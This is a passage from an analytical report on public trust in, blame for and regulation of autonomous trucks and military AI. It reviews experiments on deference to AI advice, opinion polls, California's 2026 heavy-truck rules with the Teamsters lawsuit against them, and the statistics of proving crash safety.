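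Someone who is right 72 percent of the time does better to keep their answer when a random adviser disagrees, because the adviser is right in only 28 percent of those cases. But the participants didn't know that the advice was random or whether their earlier answers had been correct. They had a hard memory task and advice from a machine presented as able to process images, so some deference was reasonable. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military targeting and that they did not test trained personnel.

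People who gave way to the robot were not necessarily convinced. In the first experiment, those who switched to its answer were no more confident afterward than before, at about 48 on a scale of 100. This is a reason for caution about a more reassuring study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, *Robots in the moral loop*. None of its participants who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may well resist moral advice more than advice about what is in a picture, but what they write about their trust in a machine is weak evidence of what they do when they disagree with it.

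### Cadets and civilians

Soldiers may be better at this than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US military cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they had enough information to work out the answer themselves.

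The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures are much lower than Holbrook's, but they have a different denominator, which seems to be every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. (With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, we would expect 1,560 such trials, and the analysis has 1,592.) For trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model gives about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Those trials include some in which the person's first answer was already wrong and matched the advice, so people must have abandoned correct answers at a higher rate.

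The same problem affects the paper's other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Participants who kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it apparently count as having rejected its advice. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much people distrust AI, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

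The difference between the groups is more believable, but military training may not explain it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is about the rate expected from guessing, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had much more experience with AI. The cadets were in a classroom, so their results may not apply to officers choosing targets in a war.

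One result suggests that the cadets used good judgment. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) as when told that it was still in training (4.6 percent). The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases.

More human control doesn't always prevent accidents, because people also overrule machines that are right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They also cite a research review that found people make more errors of overreliance when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for trucks, safety drivers will get worse at catching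 the software's errors as it improves.

Holbrook's results probably differ so much from the West Point study's in large part because of how well participants could check the AI's advice. Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's had only a fading memory of an image. An analyst who can open a recent photograph is in a position more like that of Kahn's participants, while one who has a few seconds with a blurry video is closer to Holbrook's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but none of these studies tested them on decisions to kill. Such measures would not help a safety driver with a second to react, so protection against sudden errors has to be built into the truck.

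## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

There is little evidence that the public divides into people who want stricter rules and people who want better technology. Most people in polls want rules, and many of those rules would require companies to improve their technology. Engineers may also make such improvements to a truck without a legal requirement, because they think them wise.

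### Has anyone made people choose?

No published study appears to have described an accident with an autonomous truck or military drone and then asked people to choose between stricter rules, a halt and technical improvements, though a few come close.

In January 2026, ABATE of Illinois, a motorcyclists' group, paid for a poll of 503 likely voters in the Chicago area and two counties near St. Louis. According to Miller (2026), in *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis*, respondents learned that Waymo's driverless taxis had passed more than 20 stopped school buses. After such a failure, 73 percent wanted an independent group to test the taxis before they returned to the road, and 21 percent did not. The proposal combines a halt, a technical fix and a legal requirement, so the poll can't show which part mattered to respondents. ABATE was also campaigning for a bill that contained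 the proposal.

Another survey asked American drivers for their greatest fear about self-driving trucks. Fleet News Daily's *More Than 90% of Americans Have Concerns About Self-Driving Trucks* reports that 44 percent chose faulty or inconsistent safety technology, 20 percent chose liability after a crash, 17 percent chose job losses and 11 percent chose a lack of careful government regulation. The answers don't measure support for regulation, because someone who worries about faulty brakes may well want the government to test them. The survey is also a trade-press item and deserves less weight than the larger polls.

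The best forced-choice survey concerns AI in general. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and had to choose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. The survey software combined these features at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

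Purpose mattered most. People chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. That understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and people could not choose by it. If p is the share of choices that went to safety when the purposes differed, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p = 0.56

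and p is about 0.61. People therefore chose safety about three times in five when they had to choose, which is a clear majority but far from unanimous. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were only about a quarter as strong.

Some respondents who chose innovation probably answered carelessly. About 39 percent of respondents failed a deliberately difficult attention check, and random answers pull every result toward an even split. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

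Preferences varied more by country than by field of use. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, leaned more toward safety. Well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs leaned toward it less. Left-right ideology made no difference. For warfare, people preferred government authorities to technology firms, and they favored international rules more strongly for warfare than for the workplace or policing.

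This experiment still doesn't answer the question about accidents, because "technological innovation in AI" is not the same as research to prevent accidents. A person who wants trucks with better sensors could reasonably pick either purpose. Few respondents seem to have wanted no rules at all. Their average agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, and every country's average was above the midpoint.

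### Why people can want both

Pollsters usually ask about each measure separately, so a person can support all of them. In a March 2026 poll of 2,023 American adults for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), a group that lobbies for stricter rules, 78 percent wanted companies to report crashes to the government, and 73 percent wanted a rule requiring automatic emergency brakes to respond to cyclists and motorcyclists as well as pedestrians. These shares add up to 151 percent, so at least 51 percent of respondents must have supported both measures. The true figure is probably much higher, because people who like one safety measure tend to like others.

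The braking rule requires better engineering, and so would a rule that covered the TuSimple crash. Engineers would write the few lines of code that reject an old steering command, and the law would make every company include them. Regulators can also use research to decide what to require.

Regulation and research conflict when they compete for money or time. A government could spend a million dollars on inspectors or on a braking laboratory, and a long approval process could delay a truck that is safer than the one it replaces. People may answer differently when a question mentions a cost. In a national survey by UT Austin, three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how transportation uses AI, but only about one in five supported public investment in infrastructure for automated vehicles. This is only weak evidence about regulation and research, because roads and signals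 are not safety research.

A better study would tell people about one accident and state the consequences of each remedy. One group might read that the company can repair the fault in a week and keep its trucks running. Another might read that an independent check would take six months, during which human-driven trucks would carry the freight and have some crashes too. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much delay people accept in return for an independent check.

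### Sharing the road with driverless trucks

In the Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety poll, 85 percent of adults said they were concerned about sharing the road with driverless tractor-trailers and delivery trucks. Much of this concern may not be about automation, since 83 percent were also concerned about sharing the road with large, heavy tractor-trailers in general. But people felt more strongly about the driverless trucks, with 54 percent "very concerned" about them and 39 percent about large trucks in general. For driverless cars, 81 percent were concerned and 42 percent very concerned.

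About 61 percent of respondents said their concerns about driverless vehicles would be addressed if companies had to meet minimum government safety requirements. This is the most direct evidence that rules could make people more willing to accept the technology. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and they may find actual standards less reassuring than the idea of them.

Support for particular rules is high in every recent poll:

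| Measure | Support | Who answered, in 2026 | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies must report crashes and incidents | 78% | US adults | Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety |
| Driverless cars must pass a "vision test" | 76% | US adults | Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety |
| Safety standards for staff who guide vehicles remotely | 79% | US adults | Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety |
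| Independent testing before driverless taxis may operate | 66% | Likely voters in parts of Illinois | ABATE of Illinois |
| Companies must report all collisions | 80–83% | Residents of Austin, Dallas and Houston | SAVE-US |
| Mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions | 72–79% | Residents of Austin, Dallas and Houston | SAVE-US |
| No driverless heavy trucks on the state's roads | 78% | Likely voters in Illinois | Teamsters |

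The Texas figures come from FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). SAVE-US stands for Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers who could lose their jobs, polled 600 people through an online panel.

None of these sponsors is a neutral pollster, and the wording of their questions probably raised support. Human drivers have to pass a vision test, so few people would say that a driverless car shouldn't. None of the proposals in the table comes with a stated cost or delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also promotes 92 percent support for the vision test "among those with a stated position". Since 76 percent of all respondents supported it, about 17 percent had no stated position and about 7 percent were opposed. Still, the majorities are too large for wording alone to explain, and they are consistent with the results of the more neutral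 seven-country experiment.

The Teamsters' finding that 78 percent of voters would ban driverless heavy trucks is the hardest to reconcile with the other results, because it suggests that better standards would not matter to most voters. But they may have been answering about current conditions, without proven trucks or strong rules. FOX 4 reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles and want stronger standards, although only 22 to 36 percent in the three cities considered the vehicles safe. Nobody seems to have asked voters who favor a ban whether they would still want one for trucks that had passed an independent test.

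More information can strengthen opinions without changing many minds. In the ABATE poll, the share of respondents with an unfavorable view of driverless taxis rose from 50 to 54 percent after they heard about four proposed reforms based on problems with Waymo's vehicles. The share with a "very unfavorable" view rose from 22 to 35 percent after they learned that such safety rules were not yet in place.

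Polls with no obvious interest behind them also find little enthusiasm, though they ask about cars. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) surveyed 1,112 Americans in May 2026 and found that 32 percent were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, while 61 percent were not very or not at all enthusiastic. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that in October 2025 Gallup found 13 percent thought fully driverless vehicles were the safest option on US roads, down from 18 percent in 2018. In Britain, Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) found that people asked about the benefits of driverless cars most often said there are none. Many had not formed a view on the wider questions. The Institute for Driverless Transport commissioned the Opinium poll for its own launch, so the result is unlikely to reflect what the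 sponsor hoped to find.

Most people who give opinions on driverless cars have never ridden in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. Gallup had found 10 percent a few months earlier. The number of people who have ridden in one can't have halved, so some respondents may count cars with driver assistance as driverless. If so, answers about "driverless" vehicles partly reflect experience with cars that still need a driver.

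### Jobs as well as crashes

Another common worry is job loss, which neither stricter safety rules nor better software would address. In a study from San Diego published in 2026, about 85 percent of 4,631 American adults said that ride-hailing and delivery drivers would lose their jobs if driverless cars became widespread. More than 46 percent thought widespread use would widen the income gap, while about 6 percent thought it would narrow the gap. More than 62 percent would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless car.

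The study used older survey answers, which Pew collected in November 2021, according to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*. That was before the TuSimple crash and before driverless trucks carried freight regularly. The questions were also about cars, so the survey can't establish whether fear of job losses is as strong for trucks, though it could easily be.

The study found that people with more education and income were more willing to ride in a driverless car, and also more likely to expect the technology to increase inequality and disrupt jobs. People outside cities were less willing to ride. The study's lead author, Behram Wali, argues that raising awareness of the technology won't be enough and recommends retraining workers and expanding the social safety net.

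### How opinion reacted to earlier accidents

Two surveys found Americans slightly less interested in riding in self-driving cars after a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, according to Fortune's *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016). In a 2019 Reuters/Ipsos poll, two-thirds of Americans wanted the government to hold self-driving cars to higher safety standards than ordinary cars, Automotive Fleet's *Consumers Continue to Mistrust Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported.

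The motorists' association AAA found that the share of US drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles rose from 55 percent in 2022 to about two-thirds in 2024, while the share who trusted them fell from 15 to 9 percent. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, according to Land Line's *Motorists still fearful of self-driving vehicles*. Several fatal Tesla crashes made the news in those years, but a yearly survey can't separate their effect from that of other events. AAA also found that six in ten Americans wanted features such as automatic emergency braking in their own cars, according to Land Line's *Most Americans are afraid of fully self-driving vehicles*. Many people who fear full automation evidently like safety technology that leaves them in charge.

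Automotive Fleet reported that in an earlier survey by AAA and a Harvard project, 53 percent of drivers said they would feel less safe sharing the road with a self-driving semi-truck, compared with 43 percent for a small self-driving delivery vehicle.

### Who gets the blame

After an accident, public pressure for rules or repairs probably depends on whom people blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Nature Human Behaviour), Awad, Levine and colleagues studied how people assign blame, using short stories about a car that killed a pedestrian. A primary driver steered the car, and a secondary driver could override the first. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

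In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. People put nearly all the blame on the secondary driver, who had made the mistake. The margin was about 64 points in the first study (786 people) and 58 in the second (382 people). It hardly mattered whether that driver was a human or a machine.

In the other stories, the primary driver kept going toward the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. Participants in both studies now blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. Machines received an average of 68 points of blame when they filled both roles, 57 when a human was the secondary driver, and 53 when a human was the primary driver.

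Some of that drop is reasonable, because a company whose machines fill both roles has made both mistakes. The gap between human and machine in the same car is harder to justify, but its size is uncertain. It was 3.6 points in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, 10.7 points in a fourth, and 2.6 in the fifth, which had 2,000 participants and was by far the largest.

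These results make TuSimple's account of its crash seem more important. In Tucson the software alone turned the truck toward the barrier, much like the stories in which people blamed the machine heavily. The company stressed the skipped reboot, presenting the crash as one in which humans had also erred, and people tend to blame the machine less in such cases. Nobody has tested this with the TuSimple crash.

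Awad and colleagues conclude that if juries set the standards for shared-control cars through lawsuits, they may underreact to faulty software, so federal rules may be necessary. This is plausible, but jurors hear expert evidence and discuss it at length, while the study's participants read a few sentences. A trial would probably eliminate a gap of 2.6 points but might not eliminate one of 17.

Three British experiments seem at first to contradict these findings. *Should AI be allowed to break the law*, a 2026 Cardiff University article by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, compared an autonomous vehicle with a human-driven one that did exactly the same thing. Participants read nine illustrated stories. In one, a pedestrian steps into the road, and the vehicle crosses the center line to avoid him and hits or narrowly misses a car backing out of a driveway. Some participants read that the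 vehicle was driven by a professional with "an impeccable safety record", and others that it was driven by an autonomous system with the same record. They rated from 0 to 10 how much the driver or system "should be blamed for the incident".

In the first experiment (129 people), crossing the line was legal, and people blamed the autonomous system more than the human only in emergencies. In the second (152 people), crossing was illegal, and the system received 4.54 points of blame and the human 3.86. In the third (171 people), the vehicle obeyed the law and stayed in its lane, and the system again received more blame. The averages printed for that experiment, 3.86 and 2.83, don't fit the article's other figures, which imply a gap of about 0.6. A company therefore can't escape blame just by programming its vehicles never to cross a solid line.

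The two sets of results are compatible. In Cardiff's stories, either a person or a machine drove alone, and people judged the machine more harshly. In the shared-control stories, people could also blame a human. A truck with an empty cab may therefore attract more criticism than an ordinary truck after the same crash, while a safety driver may draw criticism away from the software.

Luck affected blame much more than the type of driver did. In the second Cardiff experiment, average blame was 5.49 when the vehicle crashed and 2.90 when it narrowly avoided a crash, although the decision to cross the line was the same. So public anger is a poor guide to which faults are dangerous. The TuSimple truck would have caused far more outrage if it had hit the pickup, even though its software would have been the same.

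Participants' trust in the human driver and the autonomous system differed more than the blame they assigned to each. In both of the first two experiments, they trusted the human driver about two points more, despite identical safety records. People's willingness to use autonomous vehicles fell significantly after they read stories in which a vehicle broke the law and crashed, but not after stories in which it crashed during a legal maneuver. This suggests that people partly judge an accident by whether the machine followed the rules, so clear rules could affect public reactions as well as safety. However, the samples were small, and none of the vehicles was a heavy truck.

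### Would people accept a more accurate autonomous weapon?

Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite polls that show public disapproval. In Ipsos surveys for Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, about 61 percent of respondents worldwide opposed the weapons. In the 2020 survey, 66 percent of those opposed said that such weapons would "cross a moral line", 53 percent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 percent that they might malfunction. These answers suggest that better engineering would persuade few opponents.

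An American experiment suggests the opposite. In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) gave 999 US adults a story about a United Nations-approved operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot would decide what the remote-controlled drone hit. The other drone was autonomous, so a computer program would choose what to hit and nobody could intervene after switching it on. Participants said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

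Different groups received different information, supposedly based on earlier operations, about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Among people given no such information, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The other figures below are calculated from the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report. An odds ratio of 2 means that the number of people choosing the autonomous drone for each person choosing the other drone doubles.

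| Information about the risk | Odds ratio against the row above | Prefer the autonomous drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | About 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 (not significant) | About 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for the autonomous drone from a small minority to a majority. Much of the initial dislike may come from assuming that machines make more mistakes. When 300 other Americans read the story without risk figures, they estimated the chance of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one.

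Accuracy explains only part of the preference for human pilots. When the risks were equal, about 87 percent of participants wanted a human pilot, and about a third did even when the pilot was much more likely to endanger civilians. Who made the decision apparently mattered to these participants in itself. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey, however, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone.

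Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if they become better than humans at telling civilians from fighters, so public support for a ban may not last. Unlike with trucks, better engineering could weaken the demand for rules. But the researchers presented the risk figures to participants as facts. In a war, such figures might not exist, and any that did would come from an army or a manufacturer. The US military reportedly cannot identify which of its strikes used AI. Participants also had to choose one of two drones and could not call off the attack, and choosing a weapon for one strike is different from opposing a treaty.

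The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann repeated the experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The center's summary gives no effect sizes.

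### Which military uses people accept

Autonomous killing is the least popular of the main military uses of AI, but people reject it less firmly than the Ipsos figures suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The mildest included analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes and recommending safe evacuation routes, while others included identifying targets for air strikes and suggesting attack options during combat.

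The most extreme use was "an AI-controlled defense system" that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. It received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. In every country, people rated nonlethal uses higher than lethal ones. They were also more comfortable with software that advises soldiers than with software that kills by itself. Most people would therefore probably find the AI-assisted targeting used in Iran more acceptable than the Zaporizhzhia drone, although the strike in Minab killed far more civilians.

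General opinions about AI predicted support for its military uses better than opinions about war. With other factors held constant, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher were 0.45 points more supportive. People who were one point more willing to use military force were 0.17 points more supportive. People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points, which surprised Jungherr and colleagues. They suggest that some respondents may consider AI so powerful that their country must not fall behind.

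Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system. People with this objection therefore seem to apply it to full autonomy and not to military AI in general. About 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

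The wording probably made the autonomous system sound more acceptable than many real weapons would be, because the question described a defensive system that attacked enemy units and didn't mention civilians or mistakes. Respondents would very likely have given much lower ratings to a drone sent to find propane tanks at a gas station in a city.

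## California's rules for driverless heavy trucks and the dispute over proof of safety

In April 2026, California adopted regulations that let driverless heavy trucks onto its roads for the first time. The regulations also require companies to report problems with their automated trucks and give the state evidence that the trucks are safe, measures that are popular in polls. The Teamsters union has asked a court to repeal the regulations.

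Much of the dispute is about how much proof of safety a company needs before it takes the driver out of the cab. The most convincing proof would be a long record without deaths, but a company can't build one without running many driverless trucks.

### From a safety driver to an empty cab

*Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that California had been the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions objected that the vehicles would take jobs. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill requiring a human operator in autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, leaving the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to set the terms, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* (The Next Web, 2026).

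The DMV lifted the ban on April 28, 2026. A company has to go through three stages, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out:

| Stage | Person in the driver's seat | Test miles needed to move on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a driver | Yes | 500,000 |
| Driverless testing | No | 500,000 |
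| Commercial deployment | No | – |

Cars and other light vehicles need only a tenth as many miles at each stage.

Much of the truck mileage can come from other states. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows up to 400,000 out-of-state miles, though it is not entirely clear whether this limit applies to each stage or to both together. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm analysis, puts the minimum within California at 200,000 miles in total, so the limit apparently applies to each stage. Ten trucks averaging 100,000 miles a year each, which is normal for long-distance freight, would cover 100,000 miles, half that minimum, in about five weeks. The mileage requirement is therefore not much of an obstacle for a company that already has a fleet in Texas.

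Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the company's testing has shown no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Covington points out that the regulations don't define the term.

Even then, trucks may use only routes the company has specified. They must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fueling stations. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this should prevent unnecessary detours through residential areas.

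### What companies must report

The DMV collects mileage data and records of some dangerous events that didn't end in a crash, such as hard braking and certain system failures. The federal agency NHTSA has declined to add either to its crash reports.

The information a company must report about its testing varies with the type of permit. When a company applies to deploy a fully driverless truck, its summary of testing in other states must include system failures. Its summary of testing in California must include collisions, hard braking and trucks that got stuck but, oddly, not system failures. The DMV can ask for more information, and it probably should.

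Each truck also needs a recorder that saves at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The data would help investigators a great deal, but 30 seconds would not always be enough. The TuSimple truck swerved in response to a command issued about two and a half minutes earlier, which a recorder that saved only the minimum would have missed.

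Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can impose stronger penalties through a company's permit. It can limit the company's fleet size, routes or speed, keep its trucks off the road in bad weather, or revoke the permit.

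### The first permits and the lawsuit

Aurora and Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, received the first heavy-truck permits in August 2026. The Next Web reported that both permits are for testing with a safety driver and that Kodiak had put a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its Mountain View office.

Teamsters California had filed its lawsuit on August 5. According to Teamsters (2026), the DMV used a shortened procedure meant for regulations with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. Regulations above that threshold require a full economic impact study. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million. Riquelmy reported in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union's complaint estimates direct costs at almost $288 million and the total at almost $576 million.

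Much of the union's estimate seems to consist of money that the companies would invest in buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. The law requires a study of large benefits as well as large costs, so this investment counts, though it is a little strange for a union to object to it. The regulation would be over the limit even if the union's figure for direct costs were five times too high, and under it even if the DMV's figure were eight times too low. The union's $288 million for the first year looks high for two companies running a few test trucks, but a depot and a few dozen trucks full of sensors could easily cost more than the DMV's $5.8 million.

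The two sides also disagree about jobs. According to the complaint, the DMV asserted that the change would not eliminate any jobs. Those who filed it warn that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000. They could both be right about different years, because a company that tests with safety drivers has to hire drivers but aims to need fewer of them in the long term.

The union also argues that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists, but the case is mainly about procedure. If the union wins, the old ban could return until the DMV completes its study, but the court would not have found that the trucks are unsafe.

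The court does not appear to have ruled yet. FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules* reported that permit applications were still proceeding while the case was pending. Xavier Becerra promised during his campaign for governor to reverse the rules. A reversal would ordinarily have to go through the state's rulemaking procedure too, and the DMV took from 2021 to 2026 to draft and adopt the current rules.

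### Texas and the federal government

At least 26 other states allow testing of autonomous vehicles under less prescriptive rules, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since a 2017 law that required little more than insurance, a data recorder and the ability to obey traffic laws. In 2025 its legislature also required companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless operation. Unlike California, which wants evidence of safety first, Texas lets companies certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the conditions, and it doesn't require a minimum number of test miles or a safety case. Texas can suspend the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

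The federal government doesn't approve automated trucks before they go on the road. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, but it doesn't approve or comment on them. Covington writes that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products.

*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the House transportation committee had approved the BUILD America 250 Act by July 2026. Lawmakers say the bill contains the first national framework for autonomous commercial vehicles. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws, along with mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. If Congress lets companies in such a program bypass California's permits, much of the Teamsters' lawsuit could become irrelevant.

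### How many trucks, miles and crashes

The driverless fleet is still small. Kodiak began driverless runs in January 2025 on private oilfield roads in West Texas, which are easier to control than an interstate. Aurora began driverless freight runs in May 2025. It runs trucks on ten routes across the southern United States and planned to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026.

In early 2026 Aurora announced that it had passed 250,000 driverless miles without a collision that it attributed to its software. Aurora counted the miles and judged fault itself, and the mileage must have grown considerably since. Most of the 37 heavy-vehicle crashes in NHTSA's data up to June 2025 presumably happened with a safety driver on board. In announcing the lawsuit, the Teamsters cited problems with Waymo's robotaxis but no crash involving an automated truck.

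### What a million miles can prove

Suppose a company's trucks drive m miles without a fatal crash. The true rate could still be above zero, because the trucks may have been lucky. If fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in m miles is

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rm)

The 95 percent upper limit is the value of r at which a clean record would have been only 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−rm) to 0.05 gives rm = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper limit is

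r ≈ 3/m

Large trucks were involved in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the early 2020s, according to federal figures. The next table compares the upper limit with that rate.

| Miles without a fatal crash | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Compared with an average truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250,000 (Aurora in early 2026) | 1,200 | About 700 times |
| 1 million (California's requirement) | 300 | About 176 times |
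| 20 million (200 trucks for a year) | 15 | About 9 times |
| 176 million | 1.7 | Equal |

A company that completes California's million test miles without a fatal crash has shown very little about its fatal crash rate. Trucks with ten times the average fatal crash rate would have an 84 percent chance of doing the same.

To show that its trucks are no worse than average, a company would need about 176 million miles without a fatal crash. At 100,000 miles per truck per year, a fleet of 200 would take almost nine years. Driverless trucks don't have to stop for a driver to rest, so they might cover the distance in half that time. A single fatal crash, even one caused by another driver, would raise the requirement to about 279 million miles.

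Even trucks that are safer than average would also usually fail the test. A truck fleet of average safety can be expected to have three fatal crashes in 176 million miles, so it would fail 95 percent of the time. Trucks twice as safe would fail 78 percent of the time.

The real requirement is larger for two other reasons. Interstates have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so trucks that drive mostly on them should have to beat a lower rate. Companies also keep changing their trucks. Aurora's second-generation fleet has upgraded sensors, so the miles its older trucks drove are only partial evidence of how safe the new ones are.

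The million miles are still useful for finding common faults. The same formula applies to any dangerous event, so if no truck swerves out of its lane without cause in a million miles, such swerves probably happen less than once in 333,000 miles. That rate would be reassuring for ten test trucks, but 200 trucks driving 20 million miles a year could still have up to 60 such swerves a year.

### What minor crashes and simulation can add

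Minor crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence much sooner. Large trucks in the United States have more than 500,000 crashes a year over roughly 330 billion miles, or about 1.5 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about 15 crashes in 10 million miles. A driverless fleet that was no safer than average would have seven or fewer less than 2 percent of the time. Aurora's planned fleet could cover 10 million miles in about six months.

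However, a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of fatal ones. Human-driven trucks have nearly 90 crashes of all kinds for every fatal one. The ratio may be very different for driverless trucks, which never get tired or impatient and may avoid almost all minor crashes. If they also have a rare fault that makes them swerve at 65 miles per hour, a much larger share of their few crashes could be fatal.

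A fair comparison of human-driven and automated trucks also has to use only crashes that would be reported for both, such as those that set off an air bag or injure someone. Human drivers don't report every scrape to the police, while automated trucks record nearly everything.

Simulation can test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to try on a road. Engineers can make a virtual pedestrian step out from behind a stopped truck thousands of times, changing the light, speed and distance each time, and repeat the whole set after every software update. To turn the results into a rate, they have to multiply two numbers:

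rate of fatal crashes from a situation = how often it occurs per mile × how often it ends in a death

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a truck meets a certain kind of debris once every 100,000 miles, and that the simulation shows a fatal crash in one of every 10,000 encounters. That is one fatal crash per billion miles, which would be excellent. But if the simulated camera captures the debris more clearly than a real one would, and the true risk per encounter is ten times higher, the rate is one per 100 million miles. This situation alone would then cause fatal crashes at more than half an average truck's total rate.

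Engineers can reduce this problem by recreating events from the road in the simulation and comparing the results, but they can't simulate a situation that nobody has thought of. Simulation is better than road miles for finding out how a truck handles known hazards but worse for discovering new ones.

### How a safety case works

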